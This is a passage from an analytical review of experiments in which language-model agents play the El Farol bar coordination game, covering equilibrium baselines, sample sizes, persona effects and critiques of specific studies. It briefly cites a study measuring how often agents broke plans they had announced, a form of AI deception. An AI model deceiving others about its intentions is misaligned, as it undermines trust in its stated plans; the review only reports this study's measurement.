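With three agents and one place, going wins if neither of the other two goes, which has probability (1 − p)². Staying wins if both go, which has probability p². The two are equal at p = 1/2, and the overload rate is then 50 percent.

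With four agents and two places, going wins if at most one of the other three goes:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 1 − 3p² + 2p³

Staying wins only if all three go, which has a probability of p³. Setting the two equal gives

p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.653. The overload rate is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 57 percent.

With three agents and two places, staying wins only if three others go. There are only two others, so staying never wins, a self-interested agent always goes, and the group overloads the resource in every round. The same problem arises whenever capacity is one less than the number of agents. Johnson uses the same payoff rule and describes neither action as inherently safer, but with seven agents and a capacity of six, an agent that holds back always loses a point.

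The table compares these equilibria with those of an ordinary bar game, in which staying home has a fixed value halfway between those of a good and a bad visit. Each cell gives the overload rate and, in brackets, the probability of going.

| Reference | 3 agents, 1 place | 3 agents, 2 places | 4 agents, 2 places | 10 agents, 6 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-matching coin flip | 26% (0.33) | 30% (0.67) | 31% (0.50) | 38% (0.60) |
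| Fair coin | 50% (0.50) | 13% (0.50) | 31% (0.50) | 17% (0.50) |
| Equilibrium, staying pays only in an overload | 50% (0.50) | 100% (1.00) | 57% (0.65) | 54% (0.66) |
| Equilibrium, staying has a fixed value | 21% (0.29) | 35% (0.71) | 31% (0.50) | 40% (0.61) |

In some of these games, different explanations predict the same attendance rate. With four agents and two places, an agent that ignores the capacity and tosses a fair coin also matches capacity. With three agents and one place, the same coin-tossing agent is in equilibrium under Mori and Johnson's payoffs. With ten agents and six places, the explanations predict four different rates, but the two closest, 38 and 40 percent, would take thousands of rounds to tell apart.

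The choice of reference matters less in large groups. With 100 agents and 60 places, the bar is overloaded in 46 percent of rounds under the coin flip and in about 51 percent under the equilibrium for Mori and Johnson's payoffs.

### Why a designer and a player disagree

Suppose three agents share one place and each goes with probability 1/3, so that expected attendance matches capacity. An agent that goes wins with probability 4/9, while one that stays wins with probability 1/9. Any self-interested agent would therefore go every time. As the others reason the same way, attendance rises until going and staying are equally good, which happens when each agent goes with probability 1/2.

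By then overload has nearly doubled, but the agents score slightly better. Each wins 25 percent of rounds in equilibrium and 22 percent under the coin flip. The payoffs don't include the harm that worries the designer, and an agent that stays home even gains from an overload. Mori and Johnson call attendance above capacity a "bad outcome" in their prompt, but they also tell agents to choose the winning action as often as possible. Comparing the agents with the coin flip tests whether they protect the resource, which they were only partly instructed to do. To test whether agents can avoid overload when that is their goal, every agent has to lose points in an overload, including those that stayed home.

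Mori and Johnson distinguish between safety and payoff, but their "payoff-optimal" probability is a third quantity, the common probability that maximises the expected number of winners. It happens to equal the equilibrium for three agents and one place, where both are 1/2. For four agents and two places, it is still 1/2, while the equilibrium is 0.653. Their conclusion that optimising payoffs raises the risk of overload also holds only for three agents and one place. With three agents and two places, the expected number of winners is highest at p ≈ 0.58, where the overload rate is 19 percent, well below the coin flip's 30 percent.

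These payoffs also allow asymmetric equilibria. With four agents and two places, for example, the same three agents going in every round is an equilibrium. Each of the three loses, but would also lose by staying home, since attendance would then be within capacity. The bar can therefore be overloaded in every round even if every agent responds correctly to the others, so an overload rate above the symmetric equilibrium's doesn't prove that agents reason badly.

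### Simple learning rules

Agents in an experiment adjust their choices as they play, and an equilibrium doesn't account for this learning. A program that follows a simple learning rule and gets the same feedback can be a closer comparison than the equilibrium.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, analysed one such rule mathematically. An infinitely large population repeatedly chooses between two options, and each option becomes more costly as more players choose it. Players use multiplicative weights update, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards the option that has been cheaper. If a player currently chooses the first option with probability x, their odds of choosing it in the next round are

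x/(1 − x) × e^(−a(X − b))

where X is the share of the population that has just chosen the first option, b is the share at which both options cost the same, and a is the player's learning rate. When the first option is too crowded, X is larger than b and the odds fall. The higher the learning rate, the further they fall.

Bielawski and colleagues show in a preprint that the population settles at an equilibrium if everyone learns slowly, with a learning rate below 8. If everyone learns fast enough and b is not exactly one half, behaviour becomes chaotic. The population then has cycles of many different lengths, and some pairs of starting points lead to behaviour that is similar at one time and very different later. Even so, the average share choosing the first option always converges to b. Bielawski and colleagues regard this as a mathematical version of what Arthur saw in his simulation.

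A calculation with their formula shows that the average can be misleading. If all players are identical, with a learning rate of 12 and an equilibrium share of 30 percent, attendance ends up alternating between about 54 and 6 percent of the population. The average is exactly 30 percent, but a resource with room for 30 percent of the population would be overloaded every second round and mostly idle in between.

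These swings make the population worse off, because in this model the total cost in a round exceeds the equilibrium cost by an amount proportional to (X − b)². The average loss is therefore proportional to the variance of attendance. In the example, costs are about 27 percent higher than in equilibrium. The exact limits on learning rates don't carry over to the bar game, because the model assumes an infinite population and costs that rise smoothly with the crowd. But this algorithm matches the equilibrium on average even when it is least stable, so agents that do the same may have done no better.

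Learners can also do worse than players who choose at random. De Martino and Marsili review a simulation of a city with 200 streets in which each driver chooses between two routes. At moderate traffic densities, drivers who take the route with the better record spread out more evenly than drivers who choose randomly. Above about three drivers per street, the drivers who follow the record keep switching routes, and traffic fluctuates far more than under random choice. A group of language-model agents that does worse than random choice may therefore be failing in the same way that much simpler learners do.

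An experimenter can compare the agents' attendance with that of simulated learning rules in the same game, with the same payoffs, group size and feedback. Mori and Johnson did not run such simulations but suggest several rules for future work. One is fictitious play, in which a player responds to how often the others have made each choice so far. Another is regret matching, in which a player shifts towards choices that would have earned more in the past. The simulations should cover a range of learning rates, since almost any agent could look good next to a rule with a badly chosen rate.

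### Human groups

People show a similar contrast between the average and the fluctuations. De Martino and Marsili describe laboratory experiments in which groups of people chose between two routes every day using a traffic bulletin, and each person earned less the more people took the same route. The groups became efficient on average, but how strongly they overreacted depended on the bulletin, with the weakest overreaction when each person received individual information.

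Other human groups did less well. Chmura and Pitz (2007) studied people in congestion games, where an option becomes less attractive as more players choose it. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, attendance oscillated, often reached extremes and rarely converged to a Nash equilibrium.

The closest human precedent for these experiments is in Leady's *Essays on Bounded Rationality and Strategic Behavior in Experimental and Computational Economics* (2011). People played the El Farol game in sessions that also involved simulated agents. Before choosing a strategy for the next round, participants could see some of their opponents' earlier strategies and payoffs. They routinely copied the most successful strategies, and this flocking led to inefficient outcomes. Play did not converge to an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

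Leady's participants saw what others had done, so they could imitate one another. Agents that see only total attendance can't, so a difference between the two groups might come from the information they had rather than from the players themselves.

Mori and Johnson write that they tested whether language-model agents coordinate better than humans or simple baselines, and found that the agents do not. Their experiments included random players but no people, so they did not compare the agents with humans directly. A proper comparison would have people play the same game, with the same payoffs, group size, number of rounds and feedback.

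### Matching the reference to the question

| Question | Reference |
|---|---|
| Would randomising protect the resource better than these agents do? | Capacity-matching coin flip, compared on both overload and average attendance |
| Do the agents go more often than self-interest would predict? | Symmetric mixed equilibrium for the exact payoffs in the prompt |
| Do they adapt better than a simple program? | Learning rules simulated with the same feedback |
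| Do they behave like people? | Human groups playing under the same rules |
| How much could they gain by organising themselves? | A rota that fills every place |

An experimenter should choose the comparison before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can pick whichever one gives the more interesting result, and a group with an overload rate between 31 and 57 percent, like Mori and Johnson's smaller models, can be reported as either a success or a failure.

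### How many rounds and runs

The overload rate can vary considerably by chance in a short experiment. If the true rate is r and the T rounds are independent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/T). For a true rate of 25.9 percent and 100 rounds, this is 4.4 percentage points, so about 95 percent of experiments would measure a rate between 17 and 35 percent. Mori and Johnson use this calculation to dismiss a gap of 0.9 points between one of their groups and the coin flip. Their shortest runs had 30 rounds, which gives a standard deviation of 8 points.

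The next table shows how many independent rounds give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference from 25.9 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Comparing the agents' measured rate with a calculated one takes about half as many rounds as comparing two measured groups, because a calculated rate has no sampling error.

| True overload rate of the agents | Compared with a calculated 25.9% | Compared with a second group whose true rate is 25.9% |
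|---|---|---|
| 30.9% | about 620 rounds | about 1,270 rounds per group |
| 35.9% | about 160 rounds | about 330 rounds per group |
| 45.9% | about 40 rounds | about 90 rounds per group |

These numbers usually overstate the precision of the average, because agents respond to earlier rounds and so the rounds are not independent. Suppose that the correlation between overloads in successive rounds is 0.5 and halves with each additional round separating them. A hundred rounds then contain as much information as 33 independent ones, and the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 7.6 points. If overloaded and uncrowded rounds tend to alternate, the correlation is negative and the average is more precise than the formula implies.

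Each run may also settle into its own pattern, which longer runs can't fix. In GAMA-Bench, for example, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 41.7 to 95.0 across five runs with identical settings. If the true overload rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, five runs of 400 rounds estimate the average with a standard error of about 4.6 points. Splitting the same 2,000 rounds into twenty runs of 100 reduces the error to about 2.4 points. With that much variation and 100 rounds per run, detecting a 20-point difference between two conditions takes about six runs per condition, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 20 per condition.

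The safest analysis is to calculate one overload rate per run and compare those rates, so that each run counts as a single observation. Johnson's experiment with seven small models, for example, had 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity, and two of its conditions used the same 20 random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Johnson could then compare those two conditions seed by seed, which removes some of the variation between runs if runs with the same seed turn out alike.

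Johnson also discarded the first 50 rounds of each run as a warm-up. This makes sense for studying how agents behave after they have adapted, but in a run of 20 or 30 rounds, agents may still be adapting throughout. In that case, it is better to report the early and late rounds separately and compare both with learners that started without experience.

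## Measuring whether attendance settles near capacity

After choosing a comparison, an experimenter has to decide what to measure. No single figure shows that attendance has settled near capacity, so a study should report at least five:

- mean attendance, next to the capacity
- the overload rate
- unused capacity, meaning the average number of free places per round, with overloaded rounds counted as zero
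- the trend, meaning how these figures change between early and late rounds
- the longest run without success, meaning the most rounds in a row in which an agent did not get a place in an uncrowded bar

The table applies four of these to simple patterns of play by four agents who share two places for 100 rounds.

| Pattern of play | Mean attendance | Overload rate | Unused places per round | Longest run without success |
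|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same two always go | 2 | 0% | 0 | 0 for two agents, 100 for the others |
| Two pairs take turns | 2 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone goes and nobody goes, in alternate rounds | 2 | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| Each agent tosses a fair coin | 2 | 31% | 0.38 | about 12 |
| Each agent goes with probability 0.653 | 2.6 | 57% | 0.14 | about 16 |

The first four patterns have the same mean attendance, and the first two differ only in their longest run without success. The last row is the symmetric mixed equilibrium when staying home is rewarded only in an overload.

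Real agents can produce the third pattern. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose repeatedly between two identical roads that slow down as they fill. The agents could not talk to each other, and in one condition each knew only its own recent routes and travel times. In one run, a random first split of 21 to 29 became 29 to 21 and then 2 to 48. From then on, nearly every agent changed roads each round, a pattern that a two-round experiment would have missed. Each road carried about half the traffic on average, but the mean travel time across runs was 96 minutes, compared with 60 for an even split.

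In another condition, agents received a daily message with the name of the emptier road and a warning that others might switch to it. About 96 percent of agents then stayed on the same crowded road, and the mean travel time was 95 minutes. This was almost as slow as the alternating pattern, although only 7 percent of agents changed roads in a typical round. Ezaki and colleagues extended these runs from round 60 to round 100, but none recovered. Attendance can therefore be stable while remaining far from capacity.

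Total payoff alone is also ambiguous. Ilami and Heydari report the group's total points for their bar game but not how often the bar was overcrowded. When agents could not see one another's choices, ten of them earned 192 points over 20 rounds, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. That works out to about 15 points per round, out of a possible 64. The total would be roughly the same if the bar had one visitor every other round and was otherwise empty, or if all ten agents came in 58 percent of rounds and exactly six came in the rest. Ilami and Heydari describe attendance as "flapping", which suggests a pattern closer to the second.

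One formal definition of settling comes from research on market entry games, in which entering a market becomes less profitable as more players enter. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (2026) counts a population as having learned if the expected number of entrants approaches the range between capacity minus one and capacity. Every equilibrium the paper considers lies in this range. The test doesn't transfer directly to the bar game, where equilibrium attendance can exceed capacity, as in the last row of the table. It also doesn't limit fluctuations around the expected number. A stricter test would require mean attendance near capacity in the later rounds, less overload and less unused capacity than the coin flip produces, and no remaining trend.

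### Mori and Johnson's groups of three and four

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents competing for one or two places. The experiments included 154 agent instances, counting each run's agents separately. Each agent was told the number of players, the capacity and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds, but not that the other players were language models. The prompt also included three suggested settings, one of them an attendance threshold of 0.5, without telling the agent to use them.

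Each agent had one of six personas: neutral, risk-averse, contrarian, trend-following, optimistic or pessimistic. In some runs, the program added randomness by reversing an agent's choice with 15 percent probability. In others, the randomness came from a temperature of 0.7.

The main comparison is between smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) and larger ones (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in groups of four with two places. The smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8 percent of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5 percent, while the capacity-matching coin flip would overload it in 31.25 percent. Mori and Johnson conclude that both groups did badly and that greater capability made things worse.

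However, only the larger models' overload rate differs much from the equilibrium rate of 57 percent. If all four agents go independently with the same probability, an overload rate of 53.8 percent corresponds to a probability of 0.64, and the larger models' 72.5 percent to a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.65 in equilibrium. The larger models therefore went more often than was in their own interest. If the other three agents each go with probability 0.74, an agent wins about 17 percent of the time by going and 41 percent by staying home.

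Mori and Johnson give no confidence intervals for the 18.7-point gap between the two groups and acknowledge that the comparison needs them. If each group had five runs and the true overload rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap would be about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

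The more serious problem is that the two groups may have differed in more than model size. Mori and Johnson say in their methods that the personas were matched, but they also warn that the mix of personas and the source of randomness may have differed between the smaller-model and larger-model runs. They say isolating the effect of model size would require a fully factorial design, which tests every combination of factors. Even then, "size" would be a loose description, because the developers do not publish the sizes of these models, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5 belong to different generations.

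### How much the persona matters

Mori and Johnson also ran groups of three larger-model agents with the same persona and one place to share. The overload rates were:

- 25 percent for risk-averse agents
- 70 percent for contrarians
- 81 percent for trend-followers
- 89 percent for optimists

The coin flip gives 25.9 percent in this game and the symmetric mixed equilibrium gives 50 percent. The differences between personas are far too large to be sampling error within a run of 100 rounds, but each result may come from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Mori and Johnson did not test all-neutral or all-pessimistic groups.

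These results show that a difference in personas could easily produce the gap between larger and smaller models. Suppose agents choose independently and go as often as these overload rates imply, about 33 percent of the time for risk-averse agents and 79 percent for optimists. Two agents of each type sharing two places would overload the resource in 38 percent of rounds. Replacing one risk-averse agent with an optimist would raise this to 63 percent, a larger change than the one attributed to model size.

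Mori and Johnson describe the risk-averse group as "near-optimal". They report its overload rate but not its mean attendance or unused capacity, so the place could often have been empty despite the low rate. These agents had a persona with instructions to stay home when in doubt, so the result mainly shows that they followed instructions.

The optimists overloaded the resource in 89 percent of rounds, which is close to the maximum. Mori and Johnson mention reversed choices as one source of variety in these runs. If all three agents always answer "go" and the program reverses 15 percent of their choices, they overload the resource in 94 percent of rounds. The optimists can therefore have adapted very little to the crowding they kept seeing. The trend-followers' rate of 81 percent is harder to explain. Their prompt said that if attendance had been low recently, it would probably stay low. Agents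 who applied the same idea to high attendance would have stayed home after crowded rounds, so they should have overloaded the resource less often.

### Three clusters of agents

Mori and Johnson looked for types of behaviour using k-means clustering, which divides data into a preset number of clusters. They chose three clusters and named them Opportunistic, Aggressive and Conservative. The names can mislead, since the "Aggressive" agents request the resource less often than the "Opportunistic" ones. The last two rows of the table give calculated values for an agent in a group where everyone uses the capacity-matching coin flip for 100 rounds.

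| Cluster | Agents | Share of rounds with a request | Share of requests served | Share of rounds adding to an overload | Longest run without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 74 | 0.845 | 0.131 | 0.737 | 35.0 |
| Aggressive | 42 | 0.586 | 0.624 | 0.206 | 10.6 |
| Conservative | 38 | 0.200 | 0.101 | 0.183 | 73.5 |
| *Coin flip, 4 agents, 2 places* | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | about 12 |
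| *Coin flip, 3 agents, 1 place* | | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.19 | about 19 |

Mori and Johnson's central conclusion from this analysis is that no cluster behaves like a coin-flipping agent, a pattern they would have called "Steady". But the Aggressive cluster's averages are close to those of a coin-flipping agent in a group of four. The algorithm was set to find three clusters, so it could not have produced a fourth for coin-flippers and would probably have grouped them with the Aggressive agents. Request rates in that cluster vary widely, so only some of its members may resemble coin-flippers. Comparing each agent with simulated coin-flippers from the same game would show which ones do, if any.

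The other two clusters may partly reflect the added randomness. If the program reverses 15 percent of choices, an agent that always answers "go" ends up going in 85 percent of rounds, and one that always answers "stay" goes in 15 percent. The Opportunistic cluster averages 84.5 percent attendance and the Conservative cluster 20 percent, so some of these agents may have repeated one answer throughout the game. Experimenters who reverse choices should analyse the agents' original answers as well as the final moves.

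Runs without success are also hard to compare across experiments of different lengths. Mori and Johnson point out that a 30-round experiment can't contain a run of 73 rounds, so agents from longer experiments may be more likely to fall in the Conservative cluster. Dividing by the number of rounds would only partly correct this, because longer experiments also give more opportunities for a long run. Success here means getting the resource, but the payoff rule also gives a point to agents who stay home during an overload. Three Conservative agents never got the resource in 100 rounds. Mori and Johnson compare such an agent to a failed component, but it may have had one of the highest scores in its group if the resource was usually overloaded.

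*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* calls the clusters "tribes". Each cluster is a set of agents with similar statistics, and it provides no evidence that agents formed groups. The agents in a cluster came from separate runs and mostly never played together, and agents within a run could not communicate or identify one another.

### A contradiction in the larger-model results

Mori and Johnson report that 19 of the 20 larger-model agents in groups of four belong to the Aggressive cluster, and that these agents have a fairly high success rate. That success rate is hard to reconcile with an overload rate of 72.5 percent.

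With two places, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to go. If 72.5 percent of rounds are overloaded, the average agent must add to an overload in at least three quarters of that share, or 54 percent of all rounds, compared with 20.6 percent for the Aggressive cluster.

The other 23 agents in the cluster can't make up the difference. The shares of all 42 agents in the cluster add up to 42 × 0.206, or about 8.7. Twenty agents averaging at least 54 percent would have shares adding up to at least 10.9. Even if the one agent outside the cluster had the maximum share of 1, the shares of the remaining 19 would add up to at least 9.9, more than the whole cluster's total.

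The success rates also conflict with the overload rate. If 72.5 percent of rounds are overloaded, agents can get places only in the other 27.5 percent, with at most two places per round, so an agent gets a place in less than 14 percent of all rounds on average. The Aggressive agents got one in roughly 38 percent.

The calculation assumes that the 20 agents come from the runs behind the 72.5 percent figure and that those runs had equal weight. The paper describes both sets as larger models in groups of four but doesn't list the runs, so they may not be the same. If both assumptions hold, either the overload rate or the cluster assignment is wrong. If these agents had the cluster's average share, their runs were overloaded at most 27.5 percent of the time, which would be better than the coin flip and would reverse the paper's main finding. There appears to be no later version that explains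 the discrepancy, so the 72.5 percent figure should be checked against the original logs before it is used.

### Johnson's seven small models

Johnson studied seven agents of a different kind, which use six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. The models have 124 to 410 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model receives a list of recent attendance figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each digit that could come next. It does not read any rules or reason about the game.

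A separate program turns this forecast into a choice. It knows the capacity, which the model does not, and adds up the probabilities of all digits from zero to the capacity. The sum, p_LLM, is the model's forecast probability that the resource will not be overloaded. The program then combines it with a number p between 0 and 1, called the agent's disposition:

p_eff = p × p_LLM + (1 − p) × (1 − p_LLM)

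Finally, the program sends the agent to the bar with probability p_eff. If the model gives an 80 percent chance of no overload, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and goes with probability 0.8, while an agent with p = 0 does the opposite and goes with probability 0.2. At p = 0.5, the agent goes half the time whatever the model predicts.

Because the program supplies the capacity, agents can appear to respond to it without any understanding. A model that gave each digit from 0 to 7 the same probability would have a p_LLM of 25 percent at a capacity of one and 87.5 percent at a capacity of six. With p = 1, its agent would therefore go more often as capacity rose.

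Johnson compares five levels of added machinery:

1. Each agent uses the capacity-matching coin flip. The paper's overview describes this level as identical language models, but its methods section defines it as a coin flip.
2. The agents have identical models, and each agent's disposition adapts to its results.
3. The agents have different models and always follow their forecasts.
4. The agents have different models, and their dispositions adapt.
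5. The program also sorts agents into groups with similar dispositions, which then influence their members.

Johnson calculated the first two levels mathematically and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity from one to six. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the coin flip had the least overload and level 2 had the most. Above that, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload. Grouping the agents reduced overload when places were scarce and usually increased it when they were plentiful. With 15 agents, grouping lowered overload by 11.9 points relative to level 4 at a capacity of six and raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of ten.

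### Why the results cross at half

Johnson attributes the crossover to group size. The seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one lone agent. Agents in a group tend to move together, and a group of three fits within a capacity of four but not two. Splitting the agents also limits the swings in attendance, because each group's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its size. Two groups of three and a single agent give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven move together.

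The crossover's location has a simpler explanation. At the start of levels 4 and 5, the seven dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. If all the models make the same forecast, followers and opposers cancel out, so the average p_eff is exactly 0.5 whatever the forecast. Expected attendance is then 3.5, regardless of capacity. The same is true after the agents split into three strong followers, three strong opposers and one in between. Johnson himself reports that attendance at level 5 stays around three or four when capacity is higher.

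Agents that go about half the time will often overload a small resource and rarely overload a large one. Flipping seven fair coins to decide who goes produces the same shift from frequent to rare overload as capacity grows, without any models, learning or groups.

| Capacity | Capacity-matching coin flip | Seven fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
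| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between capacities of three and four, which lie on either side of half the number of agents. At a capacity of one, Johnson's level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, close to the 94 percent for agents that flip fair coins. At high capacities, overload is rarer but places go unused, which the overload rate doesn't measure. At a capacity of six, a group with an average attendance of 3.5 leaves about two and a half places empty. Johnson recommends diverse models and learning for seven electric vehicles with five charging stations, but if about half of the vehicles try to charge at any time, one or two stations are idle.

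His advice for scarce resources, which is to use "identical cheap firmware" for seven vehicles with two charging stations, needs similar care. The strategy that performed well at that ratio was a coin flip set to the correct capacity, and its success is not evidence of how cheap language models would behave.

### Winning by staying away

Johnson also reports that some individuals profited from a collective failure. At a capacity of one, followers at level 5 won 84.2 percent of rounds even though the resource was overloaded 91.5 percent of the time.

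Under his payoff rule, however, an agent also wins by staying away during an overload. The resource was within capacity in only 8.5 percent of rounds, so an agent that never went would have won the other 91.5 percent. At least 75.7 percentage points of the followers' 84.2 percent win rate came from staying away. After high attendance, the models predicted more of it, so the followers rarely went, while the opposers went often and caused the overload.

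In Johnson's examples, such as cars that need charging or hospital monitors that need to transmit, these winners would almost never have received the resource. A study that uses this payoff rule should separately report how often agents get the resource and how many points they win.

### Does greater intelligence worsen outcomes?

Levels 3 to 5 in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* all use the same models, although the title suggests a comparison between more and less intelligent agents. The levels differ in the program around the models, which gains first a rule for adjusting dispositions and then a mechanism for forming groups. Johnson writes in the abstract that the groups form "spontaneously", but he later acknowledges that he built them in as an external layer and that it is an open question whether agents would form them unaided. The experiment shows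 that certain additions to a simple program can increase overload, but it does not measure the effect of a more capable model.

For results on larger models, Johnson relies on Mori and Johnson, who he says tested them in the same game. The payoffs are the same, but Mori and Johnson's agents read the rules, know the capacity and choose for themselves, with no separate program converting a forecast into a probability. Mori and Johnson also compared larger and smaller models at a capacity of exactly half the number of agents, where the five levels in Johnson's experiment perform about equally. The large gap they found between models therefore can't be an instance of his crossover and needs a separate explanation.

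The claim that larger models overload a shared resource more often depends on one comparison, which may be confounded and conflicts with other figures in the same paper.

### Tests with newer models

No study found so far repeats Mori and Johnson's comparison with newer models. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the size claim in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, where they had copies of 13 models play games without communication or history. They scored each result so that 1 is the best possible joint payoff, 0 is the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible joint payoff.

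In two-player games that reward choosing differently, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several smaller downloadable models, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, scored below −0.5. This is the opposite of what the size claim predicts, though Sinishaw and colleagues caution that GPT-5.6 Luna and the other commercial model ran on different systems and for different numbers of trials. Among the downloadable models, size did not predict performance.

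They also tested the downloadable models in congestion games between two small teams, leaving out the commercial models because of cost. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51 and the much smaller Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.49, while most of the others, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fell below the equilibrium. Each game lasted a single round, so the results don't show whether attendance would settle over time.

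*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a repeated El Farol game with recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But the agents announced their plans before choosing, and the study measured how often they didn't follow those plans rather than how often the bar was overcrowded.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that more capable models sometimes cooperate less when they lose nothing by helping others. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), performance neither rises nor falls steadily with the number of parameters. Ezaki and colleagues found that with its reasoning mode turned on, GPT-5.4 mini no longer met their criteria for being stuck on one road, so more reasoning does not always make agents crowd together.

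A proper test of the size claim would use models of several sizes from one family and generation, with the same personas, payoffs and source of randomness. Using four agents and two places would allow a direct comparison with the original figures. If runs vary by about 10 points, six or seven runs of 100 rounds per size should be enough to detect a gap like the one Mori and Johnson reported. Publishing every agent's choices would let others check the overload rates.

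## Letting agents talk or watch one another

Agents in most of these experiments know the past attendance and their own record. An experimenter can also let them exchange messages or show them what particular other agents did. Messages can describe plans for the coming round, so ten agents could in principle agree on which six will go. Agents who see only past choices have to guess whether the others will repeat them. Either kind of information could help agents divide up the places, but it could also push them all towards the same choice.

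In some games, players need to choose the same action. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four agents each broadcast one word before deciding whether to hunt a stag, and the hunt succeeds only if all four join. A word that leads everyone to the same action helps in that game, but in El Farol it would overcrowd the bar.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested messages in several two-player games, including Snowdrift, which is closer to El Farol. In Snowdrift, a player does best to press ahead if the other yields and to yield if the other presses ahead. Pairs of small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten rounds, and in half of the games each player sent a one-sentence message before every choice. The messages reduced the share of rounds in which both players pressed ahead, the worst outcome,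 from 25 to 6 percent. They also reduced the share in which the players chose differently, from 27 to 18 percent, because both yielded more often. In this experiment, two players who yield earn as much in total as two who choose differently, but in a bar with one place they would leave it empty.

### Separating messages from their side effects

Any text added to a prompt, including a message from another agent, can change what a language model does next. To measure this effect, Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with unrelated statements, such as "The sky is blue", and recalculated how likely the model was to change its action from one round to the next. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's real message lowered that probability by 12.9 percentage points and the unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. In Falcon 3 7B, the two had about the same effect. An experiment that compares messages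 only with silence therefore can't separate the effect of what the partner says from the effect of adding any text.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, used a wider set of controls. Their agents exchanged ordinary sentences, exchanged numbers with no agreed meaning, produced numbers without being told to communicate, received random numbers from the program, or received nothing. These differences had no discernible effect on GPT-4o in single-round Snowdrift. In repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more in the last round with any kind of message than with none, and the program's random numbers tended to raise cooperation more than meaningful messages did.

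The order of speaking also matters. In Buscemi and colleagues' experiment, the second agent reads the first agent's message before writing its own, while Lorè and colleagues hold back both messages until both agents have written. In a bar game, otherwise identical agents can use a fixed speaking order to decide who goes, for example the first six speakers. Any improvement could then come from the order instead of the conversation.

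One round of messages may also be too little. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) adapts a classic computing problem in which agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone grabs the fork on their left at the same time, nobody can eat. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90 percent of games without messages and in 87 percent with one round of messages before each move. With three rounds, they got stuck in none of 20 games, and with five rounds, in one of 20.

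Here, talking helped identical agents act differently, but each extra round of messages also gives the model another chance to reason before it acts. Having agents write three private notes instead of three messages would show how much of the improvement depends on other agents reading them.

### A bar on a grid

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 agents that can talk to one another on a 50 by 50 grid with a 10 by 10 bar in the middle. The agents all run on GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7 and start at random positions. At each of 1,000 steps, every agent moves one cell or stays put, writes a message, and writes a short memory that the program returns to it at the next step. A message reaches agents within a distance of 5, but only if sender and receiver are both inside the bar or both outside it.

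The prompt gives the agents no goal or payoffs. Agents inside learn whether the bar is comfortable or "not comfortable due to crowding", while agents outside learn only that they are outside. The bar becomes uncomfortable once 12 agents are in it, so its capacity is 11. The agents don't know the capacity or the attendance.

Most agents walked to the bar anyway. Attendance rose almost steadily to 12 and then fluctuated, settling slightly above 12 in all ten runs. Agents inside stayed put in 76.5 percent of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4 percent when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues conclude that the agents balanced a rational response to crowding against social motives the model had learned in training. They describe the result as human-like, but the study had no human participants.

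The fall from 76.5 to 42.4 percent is good evidence that agents responded to being told about the crowd. The attendance figure is harder to interpret because the usual benchmarks don't apply. Without payoffs, there is no equilibrium to calculate. The agents also don't choose simultaneously in the usual sense, since an agent already in the bar stays until it walks out.

### What keeps attendance near the threshold

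A much simpler process, without forecasts, messages or social motives, could produce the same attendance. Suppose agents drift into the bar whenever they are outside and start to leave only when it becomes uncomfortable. Attendance then rises until the discomfort begins and hovers around that point.

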